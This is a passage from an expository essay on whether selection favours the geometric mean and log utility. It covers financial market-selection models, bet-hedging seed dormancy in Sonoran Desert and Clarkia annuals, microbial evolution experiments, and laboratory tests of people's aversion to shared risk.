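| γ = −1 | 25% | 251 | 83 | 145 |

The good-period security has an expected return of 504.5 and the other has 55.5, so the risk-neutral investor puts everything into the first and loses it all in the first bad period. Dai's risk-neutral lineage avoided such a total loss because every member left at least one offspring. With separate securities, the investor can give up even the equivalent of that one offspring in bad periods in exchange for a slightly higher average return.

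Companies can ruin themselves in a similar way. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving for ever.

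### Prices that depend on who owns the wealth

Kelly's gambler faced fixed odds, but in a securities market, the more money investors put into a security, the less it returns per unit invested. Blume and Easley's 1992 model allows for this. Each investor has a saving rule, which sets the fraction of wealth it invests at each date, and a portfolio rule, which divides those savings among Arrow securities. Investors need not choose these rules by maximising anything.

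Any two investors pay the same price for the same security, so the price cancels out when we compare them. Suppose that all income comes from the securities, that investor i saves a fraction δ_i of its wealth, and that it puts a fraction α_i,s of those savings into the security for state s. If state s occurs, the ratio of i's wealth to j's multiplies by (δ_i × α_i,s)/(δ_j × α_j,s). Investor i's expected log gain on j in each period is therefore:

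log(δ_i/δ_j) + Σ p_s log(α_i,s/α_j,s)

Here p_s is the true probability of state s. The first term depends only on saving. For any given rival, the second term is largest when i divides its savings in proportion to the true probabilities, whatever the prices are. An investor with log utility and correct beliefs divides its savings this way.

As Blume and Easley summarise the 1992 result, if a single investor's rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that investor eventually owns everything, and prices settle where they would be if nobody else were trading. Log utility with correct beliefs leads to such a rule if the investor is patient enough. A log investor saves a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount factor, the weight it gives next period's utility relative to this period's, and that fraction must be at least as large as anybody else's saving rate.

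The condition on saving can decide which investor takes over the market. Suppose a log investor with correct beliefs saves 90 per cent of its wealth and divides it equally between the two securities. If a rival saved the same share of its wealth but divided it 60 to 40, it would lose about 2 per cent per period relative to the log investor. If the rival saves 95 per cent, however, it typically gains more than 3 per cent per period on the log investor and takes over the market.

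An investor with correct beliefs but a different utility function can also lose out to a mistaken log investor. Suppose the market's total payout is about nine times as large in good periods as in bad ones, and everybody saves the same fraction. An investor with γ = ½ knows the odds are even but puts between 75 and 80 per cent of its savings into the good-period security, depending on how much of the market it owns. A log investor who wrongly believes that 70 per cent of periods are good puts in 70 per cent. That is closer to the ideal 50 per cent, so the mistaken investor's wealth typically grows by about 6 per cent or more per period relative to the accurate investor's, until the accurate investor has almost nothing.

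In the same market, a risk-neutral investor trading alongside an accurate log investor can avoid immediate ruin if it owns more than about 80 per cent of the wealth. Its purchases then lower the return on the good-period security until both securities have the same expected return, and it holds some of each. But the log investor's share still tends to grow. Once the risk-neutral investor's share falls below about 80 per cent, it puts all its wealth into the good-period security and loses everything in the next bad period.

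### Investors who choose how much to save

A fixed saving rate is a strong assumption, because people who care about future consumption can save more in some periods than in others. When investors choose their saving optimally, log utility can lose its advantage. Alvaro Sandroni showed this in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) for an economy whose wealth consists of claims on productive assets. If investors are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk.

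Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy that meets a few general conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that investors can trade claims on every possible state. Total income must stay between two fixed positive limits. The value an investor places on an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. This last condition excludes exact risk neutrality, but every power utility with γ below 1 meets it.

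Blume and Easley explain the argument for states that are independent from one period to the next.

1. Trade continues until no exchange could benefit both sides. For any two investors, this fixes how the marginal utility of one, the value it places on an extra unit of consumption, compares with that of the other after every history.
2. The ratio of i's marginal utility to j's after t periods is a constant × (β_j/β_i)^t × P_j/P_i. Here β is an investor's discount factor, and P is the probability that it gave in advance to the history that actually occurred.
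3. By the law of large numbers, the average log of this ratio per period approaches s_j − s_i. The survival index s is log β minus the investor's forecasting error, which is Σ p_s log(p_s/b_s), where b_s is the probability it assigns to state s.
4. If i has the lower index, the ratio grows without limit. Investor j can't consume more than the economy's limited total, so its marginal utility can't fall to zero. Investor i's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, and its consumption must shrink to nothing.

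The index includes patience but not attitude to risk, and patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose one investor knows that good periods have a probability of 50 per cent and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another thinks the probability is 60 per cent and has a discount factor of 0.98. Their indices are about −0.051 and −0.041, so the accurate investor vanishes and prices then permanently reflect the survivor's mistaken belief.

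### How saving offsets a risky portfolio

An example with two investors shows why log utility no longer wins. Both investors know the odds and have a discount factor of 0.9, and they share a total income of 12 units in good periods and 2 in bad ones. One has γ = ½ and the other has log utility. In one possible equilibrium, the investor with γ = ½ consumes 9 units in good periods and 1 in bad ones, while the log investor consumes 3 and 1. For each investor, an extra unit is worth one-third as much in a good period as in a bad one, so neither can gain from further trade.

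| | γ = ½ | Log utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth saved in a good period | 85.7% | 90% |
| Wealth saved in a bad period | 94.7% | 90% |
| Savings in the good-period security | 52.5% | 50% |

The first investor holds a riskier portfolio, which by itself would make its wealth fall behind by about 0.125 per cent per period. But it also saves more after bad periods and less after good ones, which raises its average log saving rate by just enough to cancel this loss. The same pattern of consumption can therefore continue for ever. In the 1992 model, saving rates are fixed, so the investor can't make this adjustment, and the small loss from the portfolio accumulates until the log investor owns everything.

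Even an exactly risk-neutral investor can last in this economy. If it has the same beliefs and discount factor as the log investor, it can in effect insure the log investor. The log investor then consumes 1 unit in every period, while the risk-neutral investor consumes either 11 or 1. Prices adjust until both securities have the same expected return, so the risk-neutral investor has no reason to put all its wealth into one of them.

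The 1992 paper supports log utility less strongly than Hanson's citation suggests. Its conclusion holds for investors who all save at the same fixed rate, but risk-neutral and log-utility investors can coexist when total income is limited and investors choose how much to save.

### Growing economies

The argument for ignoring risk attitudes fails if total income grows without limit, because investor j's marginal utility can then fall towards zero at a rate that depends on γ. For power utilities, Blume and Easley find that the new survival index equals the old one plus γ times the economy's growth rate. If beliefs and patience are equal, selection therefore favours the investor with the highest γ, who is closest to risk neutrality, when the economy is growing, and the most cautious investor when it is shrinking.

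Suppose that total income grows by 2 per cent a year in every state. An investor with γ = ½ then gains about 0.01 on its index compared with an investor with log utility. If it wrongly believes that good periods have a probability of 55 per cent instead of 50, it loses only about 0.005. It therefore still drives out a log investor with correct beliefs, but slowly. Once the log investor's share is small, it takes about 140 years to halve.

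Investors with a higher γ have an advantage because they save more. Consumption will be higher next year, which makes most people less willing to postpone some of this year's, but this affects an investor with a higher γ less. In a market dominated by log investors who save 90 per cent of their wealth, an investor with γ = ½ would save about 91.8 per cent. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy with no uncertainty, so it is misleading to credit the result to attitudes to risk. In this kind of utility function, γ determines both how much risk investors will accept and how willing they are to postpone consumption.

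Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, reached a similar conclusion for investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. His survival index combines accuracy, patience and relative risk aversion. Greater accuracy and patience lower the index, and the investor with the lowest index survives. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs can't survive in the long run.

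That last result doesn't extend to every utility function. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies investors who differ only in their beliefs. The more accurate investor wins if total income is limited, or if relative risk aversion never exceeds some fixed level. Otherwise, an inaccurate investor may survive if risk aversion rises fast enough with consumption, because a large difference in marginal utility then means only a small difference in consumption. In one of the paper's examples, the two investors end up consuming equal shares even though their disagreement keeps growing. As in the turnpike theorems, the outcome depends on the shape of utility at very high levels of wealth.

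### Incomplete markets and other preferences

Accurate investors can also lose when they cannot bet against a rival's mistake. Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors can save only by buying a single asset from a third. The asset always doubles their money. One investor knows this, while the other always expects the asset to triple it. Both have γ = ½ and the same discount factor.

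An investor with γ = ½ saves more when it expects a higher return, so the accurate investor saves 25 per cent of its wealth and the optimist saves 37.5 per cent. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 2.5 per cent in nine periods. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows how a mistake can help an investor by making it save more. In a version with a complete set of securities, the optimist would lose its wealth by betting on returns that don't occur.

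The example depends on the investors' attitude to risk. A log investor saves the same fraction whatever return it expects, so optimism wouldn't change its saving. With γ below 0, the optimist would save less than the accurate investor and fall behind. Blume and Easley also credit Sandroni with observing that markets favour log investors with correct beliefs even when the markets are incomplete, meaning that investors can't trade every risk.

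In 2008 Scott Condie considered investors who don't maximise expected utility. They are unsure of the odds and judge each portfolio by the worst probabilities they consider possible. Blume and Easley report that they can survive alongside expected-utility maximisers with accurate beliefs if total income never varies, because they can hold a riskless portfolio. But if total income is risky and the true odds lie well inside the range they consider possible, these investors vanish. Either they avoid the market's risk and miss the reward for bearing it, or they bear it and behave like investors with mistaken beliefs.

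Investors might also judge their consumption against other people's, which resembles valuing relative offspring numbers. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) includes such preferences in a model with complete markets, along with differences in beliefs, patience and risk aversion. It largely confirms the market selection hypothesis.

More recent work has focused on how quickly investors learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares investors who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule with investors who use algorithms designed to limit regret, the shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An investor survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. Because wealth compounds, even a small difference in learning speed can decide who survives. All the investors in this model aim to maximise the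 logarithm of wealth, so it doesn't test whether log utility beats other attitudes to risk.

### Wealth and offspring

Wealth shares can follow the same equations as biological populations. The economist Norman shows that when investors have log utility and the economy's next state depends only on its present one, their shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) instead assumes replicator dynamics and examines when investors with limited reasoning can persist. In that model, their persistence depends on how the types affect each other's returns and on differences in the costs and obstacles the types face. Blume and Easley had already objected to models that assume these dynamics for social learning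 without showing how investors come to copy one another.

Relative returns also behave like relative offspring numbers. If accurate log investors own almost the whole market, the market's wealth multiplies by 504.5 in good periods and 55.5 in bad ones at the prices used earlier. A small risk-neutral investor's wealth multiplies by 1,009 in good periods and 0 in bad ones, so its return relative to the market is 2 or 0, with an average of 1. A log investor's relative return is always 1. The risk-neutral investor's expected market share stays the same, but one bad period removes it permanently. In the divided lineage, when a risk-taker leaves few offspring, its relatives carry on the same inherited rule. An investor has to divide its own wealth between the securities, so log utility, which described only the lineage in that case, describes the individual investor here.

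Facing independent risks doesn't protect investors the way it protects lineages. In 1991 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that overconfident investors could thrive as a group even though each one's share of wealth would probably fall, because a lucky few would gain enough to make up for the others' losses. Blume and Easley reply that this can't last with a fixed number of investors. If each overconfident investor's share shrinks to nothing, the group's total share does too, as with the regions that never mix. Lineages are different because they grow by adding members who each toss their own coin, while a growing fortune still depends on a single toss unless its owner spreads it over separate bets.

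Blume and Easley describe their models as economic rather than biological, since markets have no clear counterpart to genes or species. Investors can also change their rules by copying others. Where people trade quickly, wealth may change hands before many of them learn anything, but in a slow market, such as housing in a small town, they may learn first. Market selection changes how much wealth is held by people with a given attitude to risk, not how many people have that attitude. For it to make log utility common among people, heirs would have to inherit the attitude along with the money, and richer families would have to leave more descendants.

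## Desert plants that hold back seed

Many annual plants face a problem much like Dai's gamble. Each plant lives for less than a year, and its seeds either germinate in the next growing season or stay dormant in the soil. Seedlings that come up before a drought may all die without setting seed. Dormant seeds produce nothing that year, but many survive to the next. Ecologists have counted such plants in the same places for decades, so their records can help show whether selection has favoured a high average yield or long-run growth.

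### Cohen's model

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction of seeds should germinate each year to maximise a lineage's long-run growth. Donaldson-Matasci (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, cites that paper and earlier ones by Dempster (1955) and Levins (1962) for the result that a population facing shared risk grows according to its geometric mean fitness. Biologists had this result decades before Sinn and Robson wrote about risk preferences.

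Suppose a fraction g of the seeds germinates and each germinating seed yields Y new seeds, where Y depends on the year. A fraction s of the other seeds survives in the soil. The total number of seeds is then multiplied by gY + s(1 − g). All the seedlings experience the same year, so they all face the same risk.

For example, suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, that a germinated seed yields 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and that 80 per cent of dormant seeds survive each year.

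| Seeds that germinate | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 37.5% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| All | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Arithmetic mean growth is highest when every seed germinates, but the first bad year ends the lineage. Geometric mean growth is highest when 37.5 per cent of the seeds germinate. Good years then double the number of seeds and bad years halve it, so over the long run the lineage typically neither grows nor shrinks. With any other fraction, it shrinks.

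The calculation is the same as for dividing a lineage between Dai's two options. If bad years yield nothing and good years occur with probability p, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is (pY − s)/(Y − s). This fraction approaches p as the yield in good years rises but is always below it, so the share of seeds that germinate shouldn't exceed the share of years that are good.

A seed with log utility over its own results would never germinate, and a lineage of such seeds would shrink by 20 per cent a year. When the best fraction of seeds germinates, germinating and staying dormant give the same expected relative number, as the two options do in Dai's gamble.

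To divide in this way, seeds with the same genes must behave differently under the same conditions. Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024), in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, review evidence that they do. Genetically identical seeds of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant widely used in laboratories, germinate at different times, which could protect a lineage against unpredictable lethal stresses. Biologists understand fairly well what makes seeds more or less dormant overall, but they know little about why identical seeds from the same batch differ.

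### When waiting pays

Low germination isn't always good for a lineage. Heller and Nehama's condition for dividing a lineage implies that some seeds should stay dormant only if survival in the soil is higher than the harmonic mean of the yields. In the example, this means a bad year must yield less than about 0.44 seeds per germinated seed. If bad years yielded half a seed instead of none, every seed should germinate, even though the lineage would still halve in every bad year.

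A convincing field test has to check the prediction that holding back seed, compared with full germination, lowers the arithmetic mean growth factor, reduces its variance and raises the geometric mean. Counting dormant seeds is not enough for this, so researchers also have to measure survival in the soil and yields over many years, including bad ones. A stronger test also compares the observed germination fraction with the best one.

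In a 2011 review, the biologist Andrew Simons found plausible cases of bet-hedging in 16 phyla and more than 100 studies, but most of the evidence was of the weaker kinds. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes several forms of bet-hedging as putative, including breeding more than once, dormant periods of varying length and offspring of varying size, and singles out delayed germination in the Sonoran Desert as clearly demonstrated.

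### Annual plants of the Sonoran Desert

The Sonoran Desert evidence comes largely from winter annuals on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona. *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals* describes an experiment on eight species. The researchers varied summer temperature and rainfall, the temperature and day length during germination, and the date of the trial. Under every combination of treatments, many living seeds stayed dormant, and usually fewer than half germinated. Unsuitable conditions of the kinds tested therefore don't fully explain the dormancy.

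Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, tested whether riskier species hold back more seed. He compared ten species using long-term records of how many seedlings survived and how many seeds they produced. In species whose success varied more from year to year, a smaller fraction of seeds germinated, as Cohen's model predicts. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* attributes this variation over 21 years of records to growing-season rainfall, which affects some species more than others. Average germination ranged from roughly 10 to 80 per cent across the species.

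The range is wide, but a comparison of ten species can't rule out every other explanation, such as differences in seed size or ancestry. It also shows only that germination varies in the predicted direction, not that each species benefits from its own level of dormancy.

In 2014 Jennifer Gremer and Venable addressed the second problem in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants*. They used the long-term records to build population models for 12 species and calculated how population growth would change with the fraction of seeds that germinated. Delayed germination met the criteria for bet-hedging in all 12. The observed fractions were lower than the best fractions in models that ignored competition between plants, but closely matched those in models that included it.

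Competition lowers the best germination fraction because it makes good years less productive. In Cohen's example, suppose that an uncrowded seed yields 40 seeds in a good year instead of 4. The best fraction is then 49 per cent, and the lineage grows quickly. As it fills the available ground, the yield falls. Growth stops when a good year yields about 4 seeds per germinated seed, and by then the best fraction has fallen to 37.5 per cent. A model that ignores competition will therefore overestimate the best fraction.

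The match supports the geometric mean more strongly than Venable's comparison does, because the models predicted actual fractions. But competition also changes what selection favours. In a crowded population, the successful strategy is the one no rival can displace, which may not be the one that would grow fastest on empty ground.

A plant's seeds can also germinate at different times within a single season. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, found that hedging was beneficial both within and between years, and that predicted strategies were again close to the observed ones. The plants also gained from varying germination with conditions, which suggests that their seeds respond to signs of a good season. These signs were imperfect, so some hedging was still worthwhile.

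### Too much dormancy in a Californian flower

A study of a different plant gave much weaker support for bet hedging. In *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns* (2023), Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues examined 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana* ssp. *xantiana*, a winter annual from the southern Sierra Nevada, to find out whether differences between populations of a single species reflect hedging. Earlier studies, including Clauss and Venable's *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals* (2000), had compared populations by how variable their environments were and had failed to show this. Siegmund and colleagues instead measured reproductive success directly.

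The researchers marked out thirty half-square-metre plots in each population. From 2006 to 2020 they counted seedlings in winter and fruiting plants in June, and estimated how many fruits and seeds each plant produced. To measure survival and germination underground, they buried mesh bags of 100 seeds in three successive autumns and later dug them up.

Dormancy protects some of these populations from extinction. In 12 of the 300 combinations of population and year, the team found no fruiting plants, and some populations appear to have survived only as seed for up to four years in a row. In every population, fewer than 30 per cent of seeds germinated on average.

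The team then compared growth at the observed germination fraction with growth if every seed germinated. Holding back seed lowered the arithmetic mean and variance of growth in all 20 populations, but it raised the geometric mean in only seven. Each of these seven had at least one year in which reproduction failed or no seedling in the plots survived.

Even that result depends partly on how the comparison treats years of total failure. One such year makes the geometric mean zero for a population without dormant seeds, so any seed bank looks better. When the team assumed 99 per cent germination instead of 100 per cent for the comparison, the observed germination fraction did better in only four populations.

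The observed germination fractions also differed from the best ones. The model predicted that some seeds should stay dormant in 13 of the 20 populations. In six of those 13, a little dormancy would have helped, but the actual amount was worse than none. In the other seven of the 20, any dormancy slowed growth. The predicted fractions were often two to five times the observed ones, and the two were not correlated. Germination also did not vary with the risks that seeds faced in the soil or that plants faced after germinating.

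A 15-year study might miss rare reproductive failures. If they occur one year in twenty, the chance of seeing none is 46 per cent. But rare failures alone can't explain so much dormancy. If germinating seeds yield nothing in one year out of twenty and 2 seeds each in all the others, and 80 per cent of dormant seeds survive each year, about 92 per cent should germinate. The observed dormancy would require frequent bad years or much lower yields in ordinary ones.

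Errors in estimated seed survival could explain more of the gap. Siegmund and colleagues found their predictions were more sensitive to survival before seeds first had a chance to germinate than to survival afterwards. The same is true in Cohen's example. If survival in the soil were 40 per cent instead of 80, the best fraction would rise only from 37.5 to 44 per cent. But if animals ate half the new seeds before they could germinate, each germinated seed would in effect yield 2 seeds in a good year instead of 4, and the best fraction would fall to 17 per cent. The researchers thought they might have missed some seeds lost to animals, which would have made their predicted fractions too high.

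Competition could also explain part of the gap, as it did in the Sonoran Desert. The model for *Clarkia* did not explicitly include competition, but further analysis suggested that crowding affected survival in most or all of the populations. Siegmund and colleagues concluded that hedging alone doesn't explain the germination they observed, and that it probably acts alongside other influences.

A later experiment, reported in *Population histories of variable reproductive success and low winter precipitation* (Vergara, Geber and colleagues, 2024), found a pattern closer to what hedging predicts. The researchers collected seeds from ten populations of the same plant and tested 7,200 of them at three temperatures and twelve levels of available water. Four of the populations had produced no seed in at least one recent year. After two weeks, the share of living seeds that had not germinated was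 more than 10 percentage points higher in these four populations than in the others.

One would expect this if years of reproductive failure had killed the offspring of seeds that germinated too readily. In such a year, only dormant seeds continue the lineage. In the six populations with more detailed records, dormancy was also higher where reproductive success varied more.

The comparison depends on only four populations with failures, and a wildfire caused the failure in one of them. Failing to germinate during two weeks in a dish also isn't the same as staying dormant for a year in the soil. Because the seeds came from wild plants, Vergara and colleagues couldn't separate inherited differences from effects of the mother plants' surroundings. The experiment makes it more likely that past failures shaped dormancy in this species, but it doesn't show that the amount of dormancy maximises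 the geometric mean.

### Other reasons for seeds to wait

Seeds from populations with past failures also needed wetter soil to germinate. This response could be a way of predicting a good year instead of hedging against a bad one. If every seed in Cohen's example germinated in good years and none did in bad ones, the lineage would multiply by 4 in a good year and 0.8 in a bad one, giving an arithmetic mean of 2.4 and a geometric mean of about 1.79. Both means are higher than any fixed germination fraction would give, so selection for the highest arithmetic mean would favour this response too. A low germination fraction averaged over several years could come from accurate prediction, hedging or both.

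In the field, germination in *Clarkia* varies with rainfall, but Siegmund and colleagues had only three years of burial experiments. That was too few to estimate how well germination predicts success, so their model used a fixed germination fraction for each population.

Competition between siblings can favour waiting even if every year is the same. Suppose a plant drops ten seeds on a patch with room for two adults, each of which will produce 20 seeds. If all ten germinate, the family ends the year with 40 seeds. If two germinate and 80 per cent of the other eight survive in the soil, it ends with about 46. The extra seeds are valuable if some later have room to grow. Holding back seed then raises the family's average output, so it isn't hedging in the biologists' sense.

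Crowding by unrelated plants has a different effect, because a lineage that waits may lose its place to one that doesn't. As in the Sonoran Desert models, such crowding favours dormancy mainly by reducing what seedlings can gain in good years. Competition and hedging can therefore both help explain dormancy, since shared bad years may be the reason to wait, while competition affects how much seed should wait.

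### Experiments with fungi and bacteria

In the laboratory, researchers can control how often bad years occur, which makes it easier to tell which of the two averages selection favours. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa* (2014), Graham, Smith and Simons tested Cohen's model on a mould whose spores can stay dormant. They let populations evolve under five regimes with different frequencies of bad years. The dormant fraction rose or fell from its starting level and ended up in proportion to the frequency of bad years. If selection favoured the highest arithmetic mean, dormancy should have disappeared in every regime where bad years were in the minority.

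Of these studies, this experiment gives the most direct evidence for the geometric mean, because the two averages predicted different outcomes and the experimenters set the risk. It shows how selection acts when bad years affect every member of a population, but not how often organisms face such conditions in nature.

Bacteria can evolve a way of hedging that their ancestors lacked. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Beaumont and colleagues moved 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* back and forth between shaken and unshaken tubes. At each transfer, they chose bacteria that formed a different type of colony from those that had started the round. At first, the different types arose through new mutations. But in two lines, a genotype evolved that switched rapidly and at random between two colony types, so it could produce a different type each round without another mutation.

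The team sequenced one of these genotypes and found nine mutations. The last mutation was enough to cause the rapid switching, but the earlier ones had changed how it affected the bacteria's success. A suitable mechanism for random switching may therefore not always be available when it would be useful, which could help explain why only two of the 12 lines evolved one.

The experiment doesn't test one average against the other, though, because random switching would have raised both the expected number of descendants and the geometric mean. The transfer rules always excluded the current type, so a lineage that produced only that type had no descendants in the next round.

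Antibiotics provide a test in which the drawback of hedging is clearer. Some cells in a bacterial population, called persisters, temporarily stop growing. This lets them survive a drug that kills growing cells, but they fall behind when there is no drug. A drug added to a flask threatens every cell in it at once, as a drought threatens every seedling in a valley. In 2016 Van den Bergh and colleagues reported that *Escherichia coli* exposed to daily doses quickly evolved much higher proportions of persisters. The proportion also adapted to how often the drug was added, as models of hedging predict.

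### Dai's doubt

Dai found it hard to think of a shared risk that organisms could reduce only by accepting fewer expected descendants. Drought is such a risk for annual plants. In Cohen's example, a lineage that holds back seed lowers its average growth factor from 2 to 1.25, but it would die out otherwise. The Sonoran Desert studies suggest that real plants also give up average growth to reduce a shared risk, and the mould evolved to do so under controlled conditions. The *Clarkia* study is a reason not to assume that every plant with dormant seeds does the same.

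His argument that growing populations split into groups facing independent risks has limited force here. *Clarkia* seeds have no structures that aid dispersal, and Siegmund and colleagues expect dispersal to do little to replace dormancy. Even seeds that travelled farther could land in places with the same drought. Dormancy spreads a lineage's germination over several years, so its members can meet different conditions even when they all live in one valley.

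But Dai was asking whether evolution had produced a *general* aversion to risks over descendants, which he distinguished from mechanisms that protect against particular dangers. Dormancy is one of those mechanisms. A plant inherits a tendency for some of its seeds to wait, and selection can adjust that tendency to the local frequency of droughts, but it doesn't affect how the plant responds to any other risk. His doubt about examples was therefore mistaken. His doubt about a general attitude to risk, however, concerns animals that weigh many different gambles, and seeds provide little evidence about such animals.

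## People choosing under shared risk in the laboratory

People weigh many kinds of gambles, so their choices might show whether selection has produced a general dislike of shared risk. Hanson suggested that such a dislike might explain why people worry more about war than about car accidents, but those dangers also differ in familiarity and in how much control people feel they have. In a laboratory, an experimenter can keep a person's own odds and prizes the same and change only whether others share the outcome.

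### From shared money to shared offspring

Experimenters pay in money, so a test needs some link between money and offspring. Robson and Robalino describe one from *Are Humans More Averse to Aggregate Risk?*, a 2024 working paper by Robalino and the economist Ryan Oprea. Oprea and Robalino assume that people who consume more tend to have more offspring, and that each person's luck with births is otherwise independent of everyone else's. Under these assumptions, when everyone's consumption rises or falls together, the lineage's average number of offspring does too.

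If shared risk to offspring slows a lineage's growth, as in Robson's model, selection should favour people who dislike having their own consumption rise and fall with everybody else's, a preference economists call correlation aversion. If shared risk does not affect growth, as in Robatto and Szentes's model, people should be indifferent to the correlation, and if it speeds growth, they should like it.

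Suppose you and another person each get 1 or 3 units, with equal chances. Your own odds are the same whether you both get the same amount or one of you gets 3 whenever the other gets 1. If you value your amount divided by the other person's, as Curry's creatures do with offspring, equal amounts always give you a ratio of 1. Opposite outcomes give you a ratio of 3 or ⅓, which average 1.67, so you prefer them. Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny showed in 1980 that someone is averse to correlation in this way exactly when an extra unit is worth less to them the more others have.

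Caring about other people's results can also have the opposite effect. Someone who hates falling behind but gains little pleasure from being ahead would rather win and lose together with others, because then they never fall behind.

### Stacking boxes in front of a laser

To test for correlation aversion, Oprea and Robalino had each subject choose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned a fixed amount per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25 boxes, and a more cautious one fewer.

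Every subject did the task both alone and in one of three social versions, each involving 30 other people and a single laser shot for all 31.

| Social version | Who chooses the others' stacks | How payoffs are related | Boxes stacked, compared with the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | The subject | Everyone gets the same | Fewer (significant) |
| Own stack | The others | People tend to win and lose together | Fewer (significant) |
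| Hanging stack | The others | The subject tends to win when the others lose | Slightly more (not significant) |

For any number of boxes stacked, the subject's own odds and prizes were the same in every version, so someone who cares only about their own earnings should stack the same number each time. Subjects stacked an average of 19.5 boxes when alone, within the usual range for such tasks, and fewer when they were leaders.

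The leader version can't show on its own that people dislike shared risk, because a leader might stack fewer boxes to avoid gambling with other people's money or because they think the others would prefer it. In the own-stack version, the subject's choice affects nobody else, but subjects still stacked fewer boxes than they did alone.

But in that version they could see the other 30 stacks before choosing, so they might have copied them. The same question can arise with a shared draw even when no stacks are visible. Crosetto and Filippin (2017), who devised the original task with a bomb instead of a laser, compared separate and common draws to study conformity.

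The hanging-stack version helps separate copying from correlation aversion. Subjects again saw the other stacks, but their own hung from the ceiling. If everyone chose 20 boxes, a low shot would hit all the other stacks, a high shot would hit only the subject's, and a shot near the middle would hit none. Correlation aversion predicts a taller stack here than in the solitary task. The average stack was slightly taller, but the difference was not statistically significant.

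Robson and Robalino emphasise that the extra caution disappeared when the correlation became negative. This counts against copying as the whole explanation, because subjects saw other people's stacks in both versions, but copying could still account for part of the effect. Suppose copying lowered stacks by one box in both versions, while the dislike of correlation lowered them by one in the own-stack version and raised them by one in the hanging version. Compared with the solitary task, subjects would then stack two fewer boxes in the own-stack version and the same number in the hanging version. Comparing those two versions directly would be more informative than comparing each with the solitary task.

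The results contradict the usual assumption that people care only about their own payoffs. The survey presents them as contradicting conventional expected utility theory, but a utility function that includes other people's payoffs can produce correlation aversion without violating the theory's axioms.

In her dissertation at the University of Kiel, Friedl reports the opposite pattern. People in her experiment regarded correlated risks as less severe than uncorrelated ones, which she attributes to social comparison. People who dislike falling behind others would respond this way. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on what a task leads people to compare, and we can't conclude from the laser experiment alone that people generally dislike shared risk.

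### How large the effect is

Robson and Robalino express the results as the exponent γ of a power utility function over the money earned in the task. They report that γ is 0.738 in the solitary task and falls by 0.0118 when the subject is the leader. They call this drop statistically significant and compare its size to the difference between men and women.

A subject who chooses b boxes keeps the money with a probability proportional to 50 − b, so the best choice maximises b^γ × (50 − b), which gives b = 50γ/(1 + γ). A γ of 0.738 implies 21.2 boxes, whereas the average of 19.5 boxes implies a γ of about 0.64. The figures are compatible if 0.738 is the average of the subjects' individual exponents, because that average is higher than the exponent implied by the average number of boxes whenever subjects differ.

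A fall of 0.0118 equals only about a fifth of a box. Stacking 19.3 boxes instead of 19.5 would reduce expected earnings by about 0.4 per cent. An effect this small would also be hard to detect. If the difference between a subject's two choices had a standard deviation of 5 boxes, an average difference of 0.2 boxes would need about 2,400 subjects to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The survey's description of the experiment doesn't give the number of subjects.

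The printed figure might be a mistake for 0.118, which would correspond to about two boxes and could be significant with a few dozen subjects. This is a guess, and until someone checks it against the original data, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

By either figure, subjects are far from having log utility over their earnings in the task. Log utility over those earnings would make them stack as few boxes as possible. But Hanson's prediction is about the growth of a lineage, and a person with log utility over everything they own could still be nearly risk-neutral about the small stakes in an experiment.

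For example, suppose each box is worth a dollar and a subject has log utility over a lifetime consumption of a million dollars. The best stack is then less than a thousandth of a box below 25. Even if selection had produced exactly this attitude to shared risk, that attitude would not directly explain a difference of a fifth of a box, let alone two boxes. It also can't explain why people stack only 19.5 boxes when they are alone.

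### Money that grows by addition or multiplication

Other experiments vary how winnings accumulate. The physicist Ole Peters and others have developed ergodicity economics, which assumes that people try to maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. It predicts log utility when gains and losses multiply wealth, and risk neutrality when they are added to it. Kelly had drawn the same contrast between a gambler who reinvests his winnings and one who bets one dollar each week.

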